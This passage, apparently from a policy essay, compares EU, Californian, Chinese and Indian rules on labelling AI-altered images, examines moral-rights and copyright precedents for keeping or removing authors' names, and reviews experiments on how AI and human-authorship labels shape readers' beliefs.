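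Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires very large platforms to reduce certain risks to society, which they can do by, for example, prominently marking deceptive pictures. Unlike the AI Act, it covers pictures altered with any tool, so it could apply to a stormy sky that an editor pasted in by hand.

Neither law requires a full history of the picture. The Commission says that AI companies don't have to record where a picture came from or what happened to it before their software changed it, and that information about its creator should not be part of the marking. A file could therefore meet the EU's requirements by showing that AI had altered the picture, without showing that a photographer had taken it.

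### California's rules for platforms and cameras

California passed its AI Transparency Act (SB 942) in 2024 and has amended it twice. The first duties took effect on 2 August 2026. AI companies covered by the Act must put a hidden disclosure in pictures, offer users a visible label, and provide a free tool for checking whether a picture came from their system (Morgan Lewis, *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative*, 2026). The original Act applied to generative systems with more than a million monthly users. If another company licenses such a system and disables the disclosures, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours of finding out.

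Under the 2024 Act, whose wording Orrick reproduces, users choose whether to add the visible label. Once added, the label must be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as technically feasible. The option covers content "created or altered" by the AI system, with no exception for small edits, so read literally it includes a photograph in which the AI only removed a dust spot.

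The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) amended the law to add duties for platforms and camera makers. From 1 January 2027, large platforms must look for provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard. They must tell users when this data reliably indicates that generative AI made or "substantially altered" a picture, or that a camera captured it, and must let users inspect the data. The platform duties apply to social media, file-sharing and mass messaging platforms, and to search engines, with more than two million monthly users.

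These platforms may not knowingly strip such provenance data or digital signatures from uploads if they can avoid it. This could be the most useful rule for photographers in the four jurisdictions, because it protects the record that a camera took the picture as well as the record that AI changed it. The platforms would have to keep the C2PA manifest from the flood photographer's camera in the file.

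But the protection covers only "system provenance data", which excludes anything that could reasonably be connected with a particular user. The platform would have to keep the camera's model but could delete the photographer's name, unless the name was part of a digital signature. It also wouldn't have to keep a caption typed beneath the picture, since that isn't in the file.

Camera makers must also comply from 2028, when new models will have to embed the maker's name, the model and the time of capture by default. As with C2PA, this data would show that a camera was used but wouldn't show that a person was holding it.

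The second amendment, SB 1000, became law on 30 September 2026, according to CalMatters (2026). The version that legislators considered in the spring would have removed both the Act's threshold of a million users and the duty to offer a visible label, according to an analysis from the California Legislature. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists changes such as sharpening, cropping, denoising and colour correction, apparently to separate minor edits from substantial ones. It also describes a new definition of provenance data that includes a picture's origin and its history of modifications.

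If the final law kept those changes, California now relies on hidden marks, and small AI companies have the same duties as large ones. The California Senate Rules Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) shows that in May the bill was an urgency measure, which would take effect as soon as it became law instead of the following January, when new California laws normally take effect.

Hidden marks help only people who check for them. The office of Senator Josh Becker, who wrote the Act, acknowledges in *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026) that websites will "look much the same" at first. How useful the marks are will therefore depend largely on how clearly platforms present the information from January onward.

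### China's ban on malicious removal

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025. They require AI services to put a label in a picture's metadata. Services must also add a visible label when they generate or significantly alter content in a way that could confuse the public. People who publish such content online must declare it and use the platform's labelling function.

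Platforms have to check for the metadata and add their own notice, worded according to the evidence. If the metadata shows that AI made the picture, the platform labels it as AI-generated. If there is no metadata but the user has declared the picture AI-generated, the notice describes it as possibly AI-generated. If the platform has only found traces of AI, it labels the picture as suspected AI-generated.

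A "suspected" label is better than a false claim of certainty, but it could still badly damage the credibility of a real news photograph, for instance if the platform's detector misclassified JPEG AI compression as AI generation.

Nobody in China may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide these labels, or provide tools for others to do so. The word "maliciously" seems to allow a photographer to remove an AI label because it is wrong. The ban on forgery might also help her if someone attached a false AI label to her picture to discredit it.

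A user can also lawfully obtain a picture without a visible label by asking the AI service for one. The service may agree after its user agreement has made clear that the user is responsible for labelling. It must keep a record for at least six months, so the authorities can find out who asked. The metadata label stays in the file. This option suits a designer who wants to put the label in a caption instead of across the picture.

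### India's exception for good-faith editing

India's Information Technology Rules, as amended in February 2026, apply to "synthetically generated information". This means pictures, sound or video that someone has created or altered with a computer so that they seem real, and that show a person or event in a way people would probably take for the real thing. The definition doesn't mention AI, so a sky that an editor pasted in by hand could count, although it would fall outside the EU's AI Act.

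Routine or good-faith editing is exempt if it doesn't materially change the substance, context or meaning of the original. Examples in the rules include enhancement, colour adjustment, noise reduction and compression. A separate exemption covers using a computer only to improve accessibility, clarity or translation, if this doesn't alter any material part of the content.

Good faith isn't enough by itself under India's rules. The sheriff's office in Utah presumably meant well when it posted the "much clearer" picture of a suspect, but under those rules it would still have had to ask whether the software had materially changed his glasses or shirt.

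Services that let people make synthetic pictures must label those pictures prominently and, where feasible, embed permanent metadata. They may not let anyone remove the label or the metadata. The largest social media platforms must also ask users whether an upload is synthetic and take technical steps to check the answer. A company that ignores these duties can lose its protection from liability for what its users post.

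### The four regimes on 5 December 2026

| | European Union | California | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The edit affects meaning, style or intent. Visible labels are only for deepfakes | "Created or altered" by AI in the original Act, "substantially altered" for platforms | AI generated the content or significantly altered it | The content looks real and the edit materially changed it |
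| Who must act | AI companies, and professionals who make deepfakes | AI companies, then large platforms and camera makers | AI services, platforms and people who publish | Services that offer editing tools, and large platforms with their users |
| Form | A mark that software can read, and a visible label for deepfakes | A hidden disclosure, with an optional visible label in the original Act | Metadata, and often a visible label | A visible label, and metadata where feasible |
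| Removal | Article 50 has no ban | Large platforms may not knowingly strip standard provenance data | Nobody may remove a label maliciously | Services may not let users remove labels |
| Penalty | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | $5,000 per violation, counted daily | Penalties under other laws | Loss of protection from liability |
| Status | In force | In force for AI companies, from January 2027 for platforms and 2028 for cameras | In force | In force |

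The EU's maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies. The 3% figure is higher once turnover passes €500 million, so the maximum for a company with a turnover of €100 billion would be €3 billion. In California, a single violation that lasted a year would cost about $1.8 million. Only public authorities can sue there, so a photographer whose camera record disappeared could complain to the attorney general but couldn't claim damages under the Act.

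### How the EU and India would treat the six edits

The table assumes that someone used AI for a picture they publish professionally.

| Edit | EU: must the AI company mark it? | EU: is it a deepfake? | India: is it synthetic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a dust spot | No | No | No |
| Reducing noise | No, unless it changes the meaning | No | No, unless it materially changes the content |
| Enlarging a blurred number plate | Doubtful, probably yes if the characters are invented | Doubtful, more likely in news | Doubtful |
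| Translating a street sign | Doubtful | Doubtful, probably not in a travel app | Doubtful |
| Replacing a sky | Yes where the weather matters, otherwise doubtful | Probably in news, usually not in an advertisement | Probably in a weather report, otherwise doubtful |
| Changing a person's teeth | Probably not for whitening, doubtful for closing a gap | Doubtful, depends on the use | Probably not for whitening, doubtful for closing a gap |

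The number plate is a doubtful case because both regimes exempt edits that make a picture clearer but not edits that change its meaning, and an upscaler can do both at once. India's definition is also limited to people and events. A parked car may be neither, in which case the definition wouldn't cover its plate, however badly the software got it wrong.

The European Commission exempts AI translations of text, but it doesn't discuss translating lettering inside a photograph, such as the street sign, where the software also has to erase part of the scene. India exempts translation only if no material part of the picture changes, and the sign would be material to someone trying to work out where the photograph was taken.

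These laws handle the easy cases well. They let people remove dust and reduce noise without a warning, which Meta's 2024 label did not, and they can cover a small edit that changes a photograph's meaning. This is close to a test of what a reasonable viewer would want to know. The drawback is that a program has to determine whether an edit changes the meaning. Adobe's software avoids this by recording every use of a qualifying generative tool.

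### The missing rules about human authorship

All four regimes concern statements that AI was used. None defines "taken by a human", sets a standard of proof for it, or stops a website or browser from deleting those words from a page.

Some rules in California, India and the EU affect such claims indirectly. California will protect the record that a camera captured a picture. India's largest platforms must check users' declarations that an upload isn't synthetic, though these declarations go to the platform and readers may never see them. The European Commission considers the setting in which people see a picture when it decides whether the picture is a deepfake. A caption reading "taken by a human" makes an invented shop front seem more authentic, so it could help make a borderline edit count as a deepfake. The publisher would then have to disclose the AI, but would not have to delete or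 correct the caption.

A company risks a large fine if it fails to mark an AI alteration, but usually risks nothing if it deletes a true statement about the photographer, so a cautious company has more reason to add AI labels than to keep labels about people. The EU requires marking systems to distinguish AI content from other content reliably, which should discourage careless AI labels, but it has no similar requirement for labels about people.

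Legislators may have had good reasons not to regulate human-authorship labels. Deepfakes were more urgent, and a law on "human-made" pictures would have to define the term, which at least eight labelling initiatives haven't been able to agree on. General law against deceptive advertising also covers some uses of these labels.

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids businesses to mislead consumers about a product's main characteristics. Even factually correct information can be misleading if its overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer and affect what they decide to buy. This is close to Saul's view, at least when somebody is selling something. The hotel's caption, "Photo from an AI-free library", is true, but that would not be a defence if the picture misled people into booking a room beside a car park.

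Adding an AI label might not make the picture lawful either. The Commission says that labelling a deepfake doesn't make misleading advertising lawful. A guest who sees "AI" on the picture could assume that software had only improved the light, and still expect to find the beach.

In the US, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices. It asks whether a claim or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and whether it would matter to their choices. An artist who sold AI-generated prints as "made without AI" would be a clear case of deception. So would a company that sold an "AI-free" badge while knowing that many holders used AI.

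These rules are harder to apply to news photographs, because a caption in a news report is usually not an advertisement. In the flood example, the news site isn't selling the shop front, and it believes its caption. The browser company may be selling its browser, or at least competing for users, but it never claimed that a human took the picture. Advertising law might apply to the company if it promoted "clearer" pictures without mentioning that its software invents details. That promotion would be a claim about the browser, and the reader's mistake about the street would only be evidence of the harm.

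Copyright law gives photographers some separate rights over their names, but a name and a statement that no AI was used are different things.

### Whether the browser company is a provider or a deployer

The European Commission's examples of edits don't include a browser that alters other people's photographs, but its definitions make it reasonably clear who the provider is. A company that offers a browser with its own AI feature in the EU is a provider, even if the browser is free. If the reader has installed NVIDIA's upscaler and the browser only displays the result, NVIDIA is the provider, and the browser company is probably neither a provider nor a deployer.

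As a provider, the company has to mark alterations that go beyond standard editing. Redrawing the shop front probably goes beyond it, but ordinary sharpening doesn't, and conventional enlargement isn't AI editing at all. The company could argue that it qualifies for an exemption the Commission allows for content generated in real time, such as video game scenes. The exemption applies only if people see the content immediately, nobody records it or passes it on, marking isn't technically feasible, and viewers know that AI is involved.

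A browser that redraws pictures without telling the user fails the last condition. Edge would also have had trouble meeting the others, since Microsoft kept the enhanced copies on its servers. Marking the pictures may well be feasible, because the software that changes the pixels could also add an invisible watermark, which might survive in a screenshot too.

Only deployers have to label deepfakes visibly, so whether the company is also a deployer matters more to the reader. According to the Commission, a deployer is whoever takes responsibility for deciding to use the AI and for how it is used. If the reader switched the feature on, she is the deployer. She is acting privately, so she doesn't have to label anything, and the company only has to provide a mark that she can't see.

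If the feature runs by default, the company has decided to use the AI. The reader can't take responsibility for software she doesn't know is running, so I find it unconvincing to argue, as the company might, that she uses the AI whenever she uses the browser. On my view, the company is both provider and deployer, and would have to put a visible label on the shop front if the edit amounted to a deepfake. A court could disagree, and until one rules, a company has a legal as well as an ethical reason to leave such features off until the reader asks for them.

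The news site is neither provider nor deployer of the browser's AI, even though its caption appears beneath the altered picture, because it didn't choose the software and can't control it. The EU therefore wouldn't punish the site for the browser's edit, but the AI Act doesn't give the site any right to have its photograph shown unaltered either.

California's law is less clear. It might cover the browser company as the maker of a generative system, if an upscaler counts as one. But a browser isn't on the Act's list of large platforms, so the ban on stripping provenance data won't apply to it in January. The ban will require a social network to preserve the record that a camera took the flood photograph, but it won't stop a browser from discarding that record when it displays the photograph.

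## Whose name stays on an altered work

Authors have long fought to keep their names on altered works or to have their names removed. In a well-known American case, the comedy group Monty Python sued a television network that had heavily cut the group's programmes but still broadcast them as Monty Python's.

### Monty Python and the missing 24 minutes

The court case *Gilliam v. American Broadcasting Companies* is named after Terry Gilliam, a member of Monty Python. In 1975 the ABC network acquired the right to show six half-hour programmes that the group had made for the BBC, as two 90-minute specials. It broadcast the first on 3 October with 24 of the 90 minutes missing. Some cuts made room for commercials, and others removed material that ABC considered offensive.

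The group didn't see a tape until late November. It sued on 15 December, eleven days before the second special. Judge Lasker agreed that the cuts had damaged the work, but he wouldn't stop a programme that ABC had already advertised. Instead he ordered ABC to broadcast a disclaimer in which the group dissociated itself from the edited version. An appeals panel suspended that order, so viewers saw only a notice that ABC had edited the programme.

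In 1976 the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit ordered a preliminary injunction against further broadcasts. The judges had watched both versions of the second special. In one sketch, a mother pours a bucket of water over the father's head. ABC had cut the pouring, so he was dry one moment and soaked the next.

Judge Lumbard, who wrote the court's opinion, thought Monty Python would probably win on two grounds. The first was copyright. The group had kept the rights in its scripts, and its contract didn't let the BBC alter a programme after recording it. Since the BBC had no right to make such edits, it couldn't pass one on to ABC through a distributor.

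The second ground was the use of the group's name. Lumbard relied on the Lanham Act, a federal law against false descriptions of goods and services. The law can apply to a description that, "although technically true, creates a false impression of the product's origin". He cited a case about an album of old recordings with a recent picture of the musician on the cover, which wrongly suggested that the songs were new. Monty Python did write ABC's programme, just as a person did take the flood photograph. But viewers could judge the group only by the edited version, which Lumbard called "a mere caricature of their talents".

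The court decided only that the group was likely to win, and the parties later settled. According to Mental Floss, the settlement let Monty Python claim the copyright in all 45 episodes of its series. A photographer is still safer relying on copyright than on the Lanham Act. In *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003), the US Supreme Court held that the "origin" of goods under the Act means the maker of the physical goods, not the author of the ideas in them, which makes it much harder to use the Act to protect an author's name.

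### Whether a disclaimer would have been enough

Judge Gurfein agreed with the result but not with all of his colleagues' reasoning on the Lanham Act. He pointed out that the credit was correct "so far as it goes", and that the Act deals with misleading descriptions, not artistic integrity. In his view, a notice that Monty Python hadn't approved the editing would have corrected any false description. If the group still disliked the cuts, it would have to rely on copyright or its contract.

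The majority doubted that a brief notice could undo the impression left by a television broadcast. Viewers couldn't compare the cut version with the complete one, and anyone who tuned in a few minutes late would miss a notice shown at the start. Gurfein replied that the notice needn't appear only at the start. The majority also thought it made no difference that ABC had publicly taken responsibility for the editing.

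Gurfein's remedy seems to suit photographs better than it suited television in 1975. A caption can stay beside a picture while someone looks at it, and a link or slider can show the original. Together, these address both of the majority's practical objections, at least for readers who notice the caption.

The wording of the notice also matters. In its notice, ABC told viewers who had edited the programme, but not that more than a quarter of it was missing or that the group objected. The label "Enhanced by your browser" would have the same fault above a photograph with an invented shop front, because viewers would not learn from it that the shop front was made up.

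### Which photographs the law protects

Many European countries recognise "moral rights", which protect an author's connection to a work even after someone else owns the copyright. These usually include the rights to be credited and to object to distortion of the work. American copyright law had no such rights when the court decided *Gilliam*. The Visual Artists Rights Act of 1990 added some, but only for a narrow group of works.

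Under that Act, an artist can claim authorship of her work and stop others from using her name on it after a change that would harm her honour or reputation. This is close to what the flood photographer might want. But the Act covers a photograph only if she made it solely for exhibition and it exists as a single signed print or in a signed and numbered edition of at most 200. It also excludes work made for hire and doesn't cover reproductions. The photographer could object if a gallery owner painted a new shop front onto her signed print, but not if a website did the same to a digital copy.

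The UK's *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* gives photographers a right to be named, if they have asserted it, and a right to object to "derogatory treatment", which includes distortion and mutilation. Neither right applies to a work made for reporting current events, so someone who photographs a flooded street for a news site has less protection than someone who photographs it for a calendar.

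Section 84, on false attribution, has no exception for news. Its main rule lets people object when someone names them as the author of a work they didn't make. Another rule, which fits altered photographs better, bars a business from dealing with an altered artistic work, or a copy of it, "as being the unaltered work of the author" if the business knows or has reason to believe otherwise. This applies even when the author is correctly named. The rule covers works altered after the author "parted with possession". That phrase suits a painting better than a file emailed to an editor, so a court would have to decide how far the rule extends to digital pictures.

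Under the UK Act, an employer who owns the copyright in a staff photographer's work can generally alter it. If the employer names her, it can avoid infringing her right against derogatory treatment by adding a "sufficient disclaimer", which the Act defines as a clear and reasonably prominent indication, next to the author's name, that the work has undergone treatment without her consent. An icon in a browser's toolbar would not qualify because it isn't beside the name.

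### Removing or falsifying a credit in the United States

Section 1202 of the US copyright statute protects "copyright management information", which includes a work's title, the names of its author and copyright owner, and the terms for using it. Govinfo's *Title 17—Copyrights* also lists identifying numbers and links to such information, so an identifier in a watermark might count. A person harmed by a violation can claim between $2,500 and $25,000 for each one without proving how much money she lost. "Taken by a human" isn't on the list, so a website that deleted those words but kept the photographer's name would probably not have removed any protected information.

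Deleting the name is a violation only if the person acts intentionally and without authority, and at least has reasonable grounds to know that the deletion will cause, help or hide copyright infringement. The test for false information is harder to meet because it requires both knowledge and an intention to help or hide infringement. A browser company that leaves a correct name on an altered picture is unlikely to meet either test.

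In *Stevens v. CoreLogic* (2018), two photographers sued because CoreLogic's listing software removed metadata when it resized pictures of houses they had taken for estate agents. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit ruled against them because they hadn't shown, as the law requires, that CoreLogic knew, or had reason to know, that this would lead to infringement. Platforms that strip metadata from every upload could make a similar defence.

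Truskowski (2022) found that American courts disagreed about the scope of section 1202. Some read it narrowly to prevent a flood of lawsuits, while others followed its text. Still, the section's protection of names complements California's new labelling law, which will protect the record of a camera but may let a platform delete the photographer's name.

### What a Creative Commons licence requires

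Creative Commons licences let authors give everyone permission to use a work on standard terms. One of the most permissive, CC BY 4.0, allows people to alter a photograph and sell the result. Creative Commons' *Attribution 4.0 International* requires them to give appropriate credit, link to the licence and indicate whether they made changes. It also forbids them from suggesting that the author endorses them or their use of the work.

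Suppose the photographer publishes her flood picture under this licence, and a travel blog uses AI to replace the grey sky with a sunset. The blog could write, "Photo by Ana Silva, CC BY 4.0, sky replaced with AI." If it wrote only "Photo by Ana Silva", it would break the licence, although every word would be true. It would also break the licence by presenting the sunset as "Ana Silva's new version".

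Silva may be embarrassed to see her name under a sunset. The full licence lets her ask the blog to remove her name, and the blog must do so as far as is reasonably practicable. She can't use the licence to make the blog take the picture down, because she can't withdraw her permission while the blog follows the terms. Other rights, such as moral rights, might help her in some countries.

Her request removes her name, but the blog must still indicate changes. It could then write, "Based on a photograph licensed under CC BY 4.0, sky replaced with AI." Readers would still know that the image started as a photograph and that its sky was false. This is a good model for human-authorship labels because readers learn about the edit whether or not the author wants credit.

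A notice that reads only "Modified" would probably satisfy the licence, even though the change could be a crop or a new sky. Authors can ask users to mark or describe every change, but users are only encouraged to respect such requests, according to Creative Commons' *4.0 translation worksheet (BY NC SA)*, which covers a related licence. The licence also doesn't require anyone to keep the words "taken by a human", because they neither identify the author nor form part of the legal notices that must be kept.

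### Alan Smithee

Hollywood directors have used a pseudonym to take their names off altered films. In the late 1960s, two directors worked on the western *Death of a Gunfighter*, and neither wanted credit for it. Their union, the Directors Guild of America, agreed that the film represented neither man's vision, and it came out under the invented name Allen Smithee. Directors later used the name, usually spelled Alan Smithee, when they could convince the guild that they had lost creative control.

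Some directors used the pseudonym Alan Smithee for only one version of a film. *TV EDIT BURNS 'HEAT' HELMER* (Fleming, 1999) reported that Michael Mann kept his name on the cinema release of *Heat* but replaced it with Smithee's when NBC cut the film to fit a three-hour slot. Mann had offered to add unused footage to fill four hours instead. A photographer could similarly keep her name on the original photograph on a news site but remove it from the version a browser has altered.

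Robert Mulligan used another pseudonym, R. Duffy, on the version of *The Man in the Moon* that airlines showed in 1992. The airlines had demanded cuts, including the words "hell" and "damn" and a child's remark that she hated church. Airlines usually put the notice "Edited for airline use" before such films. Mulligan thought the notice was too mild, because passengers wouldn't realise that they weren't seeing the film he had directed.

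The custom protected directors better than it informed audiences. The New York Times praised Smithee's direction of *Death of a Gunfighter*, apparently unaware that the name was a pseudonym. Jud Taylor, who used the name twice, said it signaled to the industry that someone had tampered with the work. People outside the industry couldn't understand that signal until the name became famous, and the guild retired it in 2000.

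Under rules that the Directors Guild of America (2020) agreed with film companies, a director who wants their name taken off a film must apply within five business days of first seeing the version the company intends to release. A guild council applies "stringent criteria" to the request, and a joint panel can settle the matter if the company objects. The director must not discuss the request publicly or criticise the film. The audience may therefore never learn why the name is missing, so this ban would be a poor rule for news photographs.

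The Directors Guild of America has a more informative alternative, a disclaimer. According to the guild's summary of a 2023 agreement, directors can request one before a cinema film appears elsewhere with a different running time, format or picture shape. The guild also prevents producers from calling a version the "Director's Cut" unless the director has identified it as such.

### A credit and a statement of fact

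These rules determine whose reputation should suffer for an edit, but not what readers may believe about a picture with a human-authorship label.

An author's consent can justify keeping their name on an altered work, but it doesn't make a label such as "taken by a human" accurate. If Monty Python had approved ABC's cuts, it would have had no complaint about its name. UK authors can consent to an alteration or give up their moral rights in writing. The flood photographer could likewise approve the redrawn shop front and agree to keep her name on the picture. But a reader who relied on the label as evidence of what the camera recorded would still be wrong about the shop front.

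"Director's Cut" is different because the director's approval is part of what the phrase means. "Approved by the photographer" would work the same way, and a publisher could add it to an altered picture. The label shouldn't replace a description of the edit, though, since readers might take the photographer's approval as confirmation that the details are accurate.

A photographer's objection to an edit doesn't make the label "taken by a human" false. If a browser removes one dust spot and the photographer is furious, she may have a reasonable claim to withdraw her name, but a person still took the picture. A photographer who wants to be anonymous, perhaps because she works in a dangerous place, can also have her name removed, and readers will still know from the label that someone was there.

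These rights also belong to the creator, although the viewer is the one misled. Monty Python could sue over its reputation, but a viewer who disliked the missing jokes could not. The photographer may not know about the browser's edit, may have sold her rights, or may not want to pay for a lawsuit. In the UK, the right against false attribution ends 20 years after a person's death, but an altered photograph of a flood can mislead historians for much longer.

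### Edits that only one person sees

Most of these rights concern publishing, selling or showing a work to the public. A browser that alters a photograph on one reader's screen may do none of those things. The table compares that browser with a news site that publishes the redrawn shop front without asking the photographer. The table leaves out ordinary copyright, which might give her a claim against the site if her licence didn't allow the edit.

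| Rule | Can she object to the news site's version? | Can she object to the browser's version? |
|---|---|---|
| US Visual Artists Rights Act | No, it isn't a signed exhibition print | No, for the same reason |
| UK right against derogatory treatment | No, because of the exception for news | No, for the same reason |
| UK section 84, on altered works | Probably, if the site knowingly presents it as her unaltered work | Doubtful, since the company may not be dealing with a copy |
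| US section 1202 | Not if her name stays. Possibly if the site deletes it | Unlikely |
| CC BY 4.0, if she chose it | Yes, if the site doesn't indicate the change | Probably not, since nobody is sharing the result with the public |

The browser's position is weaker if a company's server alters the photographs, as happened with Edge. A court could regard that as copying or distributing photographs rather than as a reader adjusting her own screen. Platforms that edit uploads, as YouTube and Tinder did, have even less basis for calling the editing private, because they show the result to other users.

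A reader shouldn't need a photographer's permission to enlarge a picture on her own screen, but lawmakers can protect private edits and still encourage a notice. In the US, the Family Movie Act of 2005 lets people at home use software that skips or mutes parts of a film, for instance to avoid swearing. The Act protects the software's maker from trademark claims if a clear notice at the start of each showing states that the film differs from what its director or copyright owner intended.

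The Act covers only films, so it doesn't apply to the flood photograph. It also covers only software that removes sound or pictures, not software that replaces them. A browser that hid the shop front behind a grey box would be closer to what Congress allowed than one that replaced it with a new shop front.

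## What readers infer from a label and from its absence

A notice on an altered photograph helps only if readers draw the right conclusions from it. In the flood example, a well-informed reader would believe that a person took the photograph and that software later redrew the shop front. Researchers have run many experiments on AI labels and a few on labels that credit people. Most of these experiments measured something other than what participants concluded from the label, such as whether they trusted a picture, liked a website or wanted a newsletter.

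### AI labels and belief in false claims

Some earlier work concerned manipulated photographs in general. In 2021, *This photograph has been altered* described an experiment with 2,440 participants that varied the source and position of the Picture-O-Meter, a label rating the authenticity of a news image. The researchers concluded that such labels work against visual misinformation, even though people are generally bad at spotting manipulated pictures by themselves. Unlike the Picture-O-Meter, most AI labels describe only how a picture was made and leave readers to decide whether it is misleading.

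Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested how AI labels affect whether readers believe a post's claim. They showed 24 imitation social media posts to 1,354 people in the US and the EU and asked whether each claim was true. Half the claims were true, and within both the true and the false claims, half came with AI-generated pictures and half with human-made ones. One group saw no labels, and another saw "AI-Generated" on every AI picture. In a third group, the researchers deliberately got the label wrong on a third of the posts.

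Labels helped participants reject false claims illustrated with AI pictures. They judged 84.9% of these claims correctly when the picture had a label and 82.1% when it didn't. But labels also made them less willing to believe true claims illustrated with AI pictures, by roughly five percentage points according to the researchers' model, and more willing to believe false claims illustrated with human-made pictures, by about three points. Participants apparently treated the label as a judgment of the claim, although how a picture was made doesn't determine whether the claim it illustrates is true.

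To measure how well people distinguished true claims from false ones, the researchers used a score called sensitivity:

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

Here *H* is the share of true claims a participant accepted, *F* is the share of false claims she accepted, and *z* converts each share into a position on a bell curve. Someone who guesses scores about 0. The average was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them, so labels made people slightly worse overall at telling true claims from false ones, though the difference is only just statistically significant.

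The group with wrong labels best matches the case of Meta labelling camera photographs as "Made with AI". For human-made pictures, the researchers couldn't detect any difference between this group and the one with correct labels. But each participant saw only four human-made pictures with a false AI label, so this is weak evidence that such mistakes are harmless.

Readers can also believe a label without changing their minds about the content. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policy, labelled as written by AI or by a human expert. Most participants believed the labels, but the messages were equally persuasive either way. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) likewise reports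 limited effects beyond a drop in perceived accuracy.

### The implied truth effect

When a platform puts warnings on some false headlines, readers find the headlines without warnings more credible, because they assume somebody has checked them. Pennycook and colleagues called this the implied truth effect. Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) report in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* that the effect persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants.

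The inference is partly reasonable. Suppose a feed contains 100 pictures, of which 50 are camera photographs and 50 are AI-generated. The platform labels 30 of the AI pictures and makes no false accusations. Of the 70 unlabelled pictures, 50 are photographs, so the chance that an unlabelled picture came from a camera is 71%, up from 50%. In general, if *c* is the share of camera photographs and *d* is the share of AI pictures that the platform labels, then

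P(camera | no AI label) = *c* / (*c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *d*))

Readers go wrong if they overestimate *d*. LeeYouk (2026), in *Unspectacular Feed*, cites an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in which only 61% of test uploads with standard AI provenance signals received a label. Readers also go wrong if they conclude that a picture without an AI label must support the claim beside it, as some of Höltervennhoff's participants seem to have done.

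In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) showed twelve Instagram-style posts to 877 people in Germany. One group saw no labels, another saw some pictures labelled "AI-generated", and a third saw the label "Misleading" instead. Labels made the labelled pictures seem less authentic and the unlabelled ones slightly more authentic. The second effect was about a fifth the size of the first, but it applies to every unlabelled picture in the feed.

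The same reasoning works in reverse for human-authorship labels. Suppose a site has 50 camera photographs and 50 AI pictures, and labels 40 of the photographs "taken by a human" but none of the AI pictures. Then 60 pictures have no label and 10 of them are photographs, so the chance that an unlabelled picture came from a camera falls from 50% to 17%. If the site labels just two of the photographs, the chance is 49%, and readers can infer almost nothing from a missing label.

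Silently removing a human-authorship label could therefore mislead readers in opposite ways. On a platform that labels AI pictures, readers trust unlabelled pictures slightly more, so they might accept the invented shop front in the altered flood photograph as real. On a news site that labels its camera photographs, readers might suspect that AI had invented the whole flood.

These are predictions. Mitrevska and colleagues point out that nobody has yet tested whether labelling some content as human-made reduces confidence in unlabelled content.

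### What a photographer's credit adds

An experiment in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (Adena, Alabrese and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing the removal of a human credit. The researchers asked 2,870 adults in the UK to read a real article about protests in California from The Conversation, a news site written by academics. The article came with either the original news agency photograph or a closely matched picture that the researchers had made with DALL·E, an AI image generator. Half of the people who saw the photograph also saw the credit "EPA-EFE/Caroline Brehman", and half of those who saw the AI picture also saw a label saying it was AI-generated. Participants then chose whether to receive the site's newsletter, and afterwards said whether they thought the picture was AI-generated.

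| Picture | Said it was AI-generated | Wanted the newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| Real photograph, no credit | 47.2% | 36.5% |
| Real photograph, photographer's credit | 42.9% | 39.3% |
| AI picture, no label | 45.8% | 37.0% |
| AI picture, AI label | 51.6% | 37.2% |

Without the credit, 4.3 percentage points more people thought the real photograph was AI-generated. With about 700 people in each group, chance alone could produce a difference of that size. The differences in demand for the newsletter were also too small to be statistically significant.

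Losing an ordinary credit therefore seems to do little damage, mainly because the credit did little to convince people that the photograph was real. Of the people who saw a real photograph with the photographer's name beneath it, 43% still said AI had made it. Many of them may have been guessing, since the question came after the article and didn't allow "not sure" as an answer. A credit also gives a name without mentioning AI, so the words "taken by a human" might work better. The experiment used an unaltered photograph, so it didn't test what happens when a credit stays on an edited picture.

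Yang, Liu, He and Chu tested a more explicit label in a study published in Frontiers in Computer Science. According to Pipeline Mag's *AI Images Only Lose Trust Once Someone Suspects They're Fake* (2026), an article written by AI, they showed 276 people a product page for a power bank or a perfume. The picture had an "AI-generated" watermark, a "human-generated" watermark or neither. The AI watermark reduced the perceived authenticity of the power bank's page by about half a point, which was barely significant (p = 0.049). Across both products, the drop was 0.27 points and not significant. The "human-generated" watermark had no significant effect on authenticity or on the two other reactions they measured.

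Pipeline Mag goes too far in concluding that a company can lose trust by admitting it used AI but can't gain any by confirming that a human made the picture. If the researchers divided people evenly, only about 46 saw each combination of product and watermark, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Shoppers may also care much less about who photographed a power bank than news readers care about who photographed a flood. The AI watermark had a positive direct effect on people's intention to buy, which shows that a commercial outcome can be a poor measure of what someone believes about a picture.

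Long, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions of AI-Generated Profile Pictures*, compared an AI label with a photographer's credit on headshots. In December 2023 they asked 817 American adults to judge three pictures each, from a set containing a professional photograph and an AI-generated portrait of each of 12 people. The caption said either that an AI tool had generated the image from real photos of the person, or "This photo was taken by Stunning Headshots LLC." Some participants saw false captions.

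Pictures with the AI caption scored 0.15 points lower for quality on a seven-point scale than pictures with the photographer's credit. Portraits that AI had actually generated scored 0.21 points higher than the photographs. Neither the caption nor how the picture was made reliably changed how trustworthy or attractive the person in it seemed. Further analysis suggested that people who thought they knew little about AI judged the pictures and the people in them more harshly when they saw the AI caption, while people who felt knowledgeable judged them more favourably.

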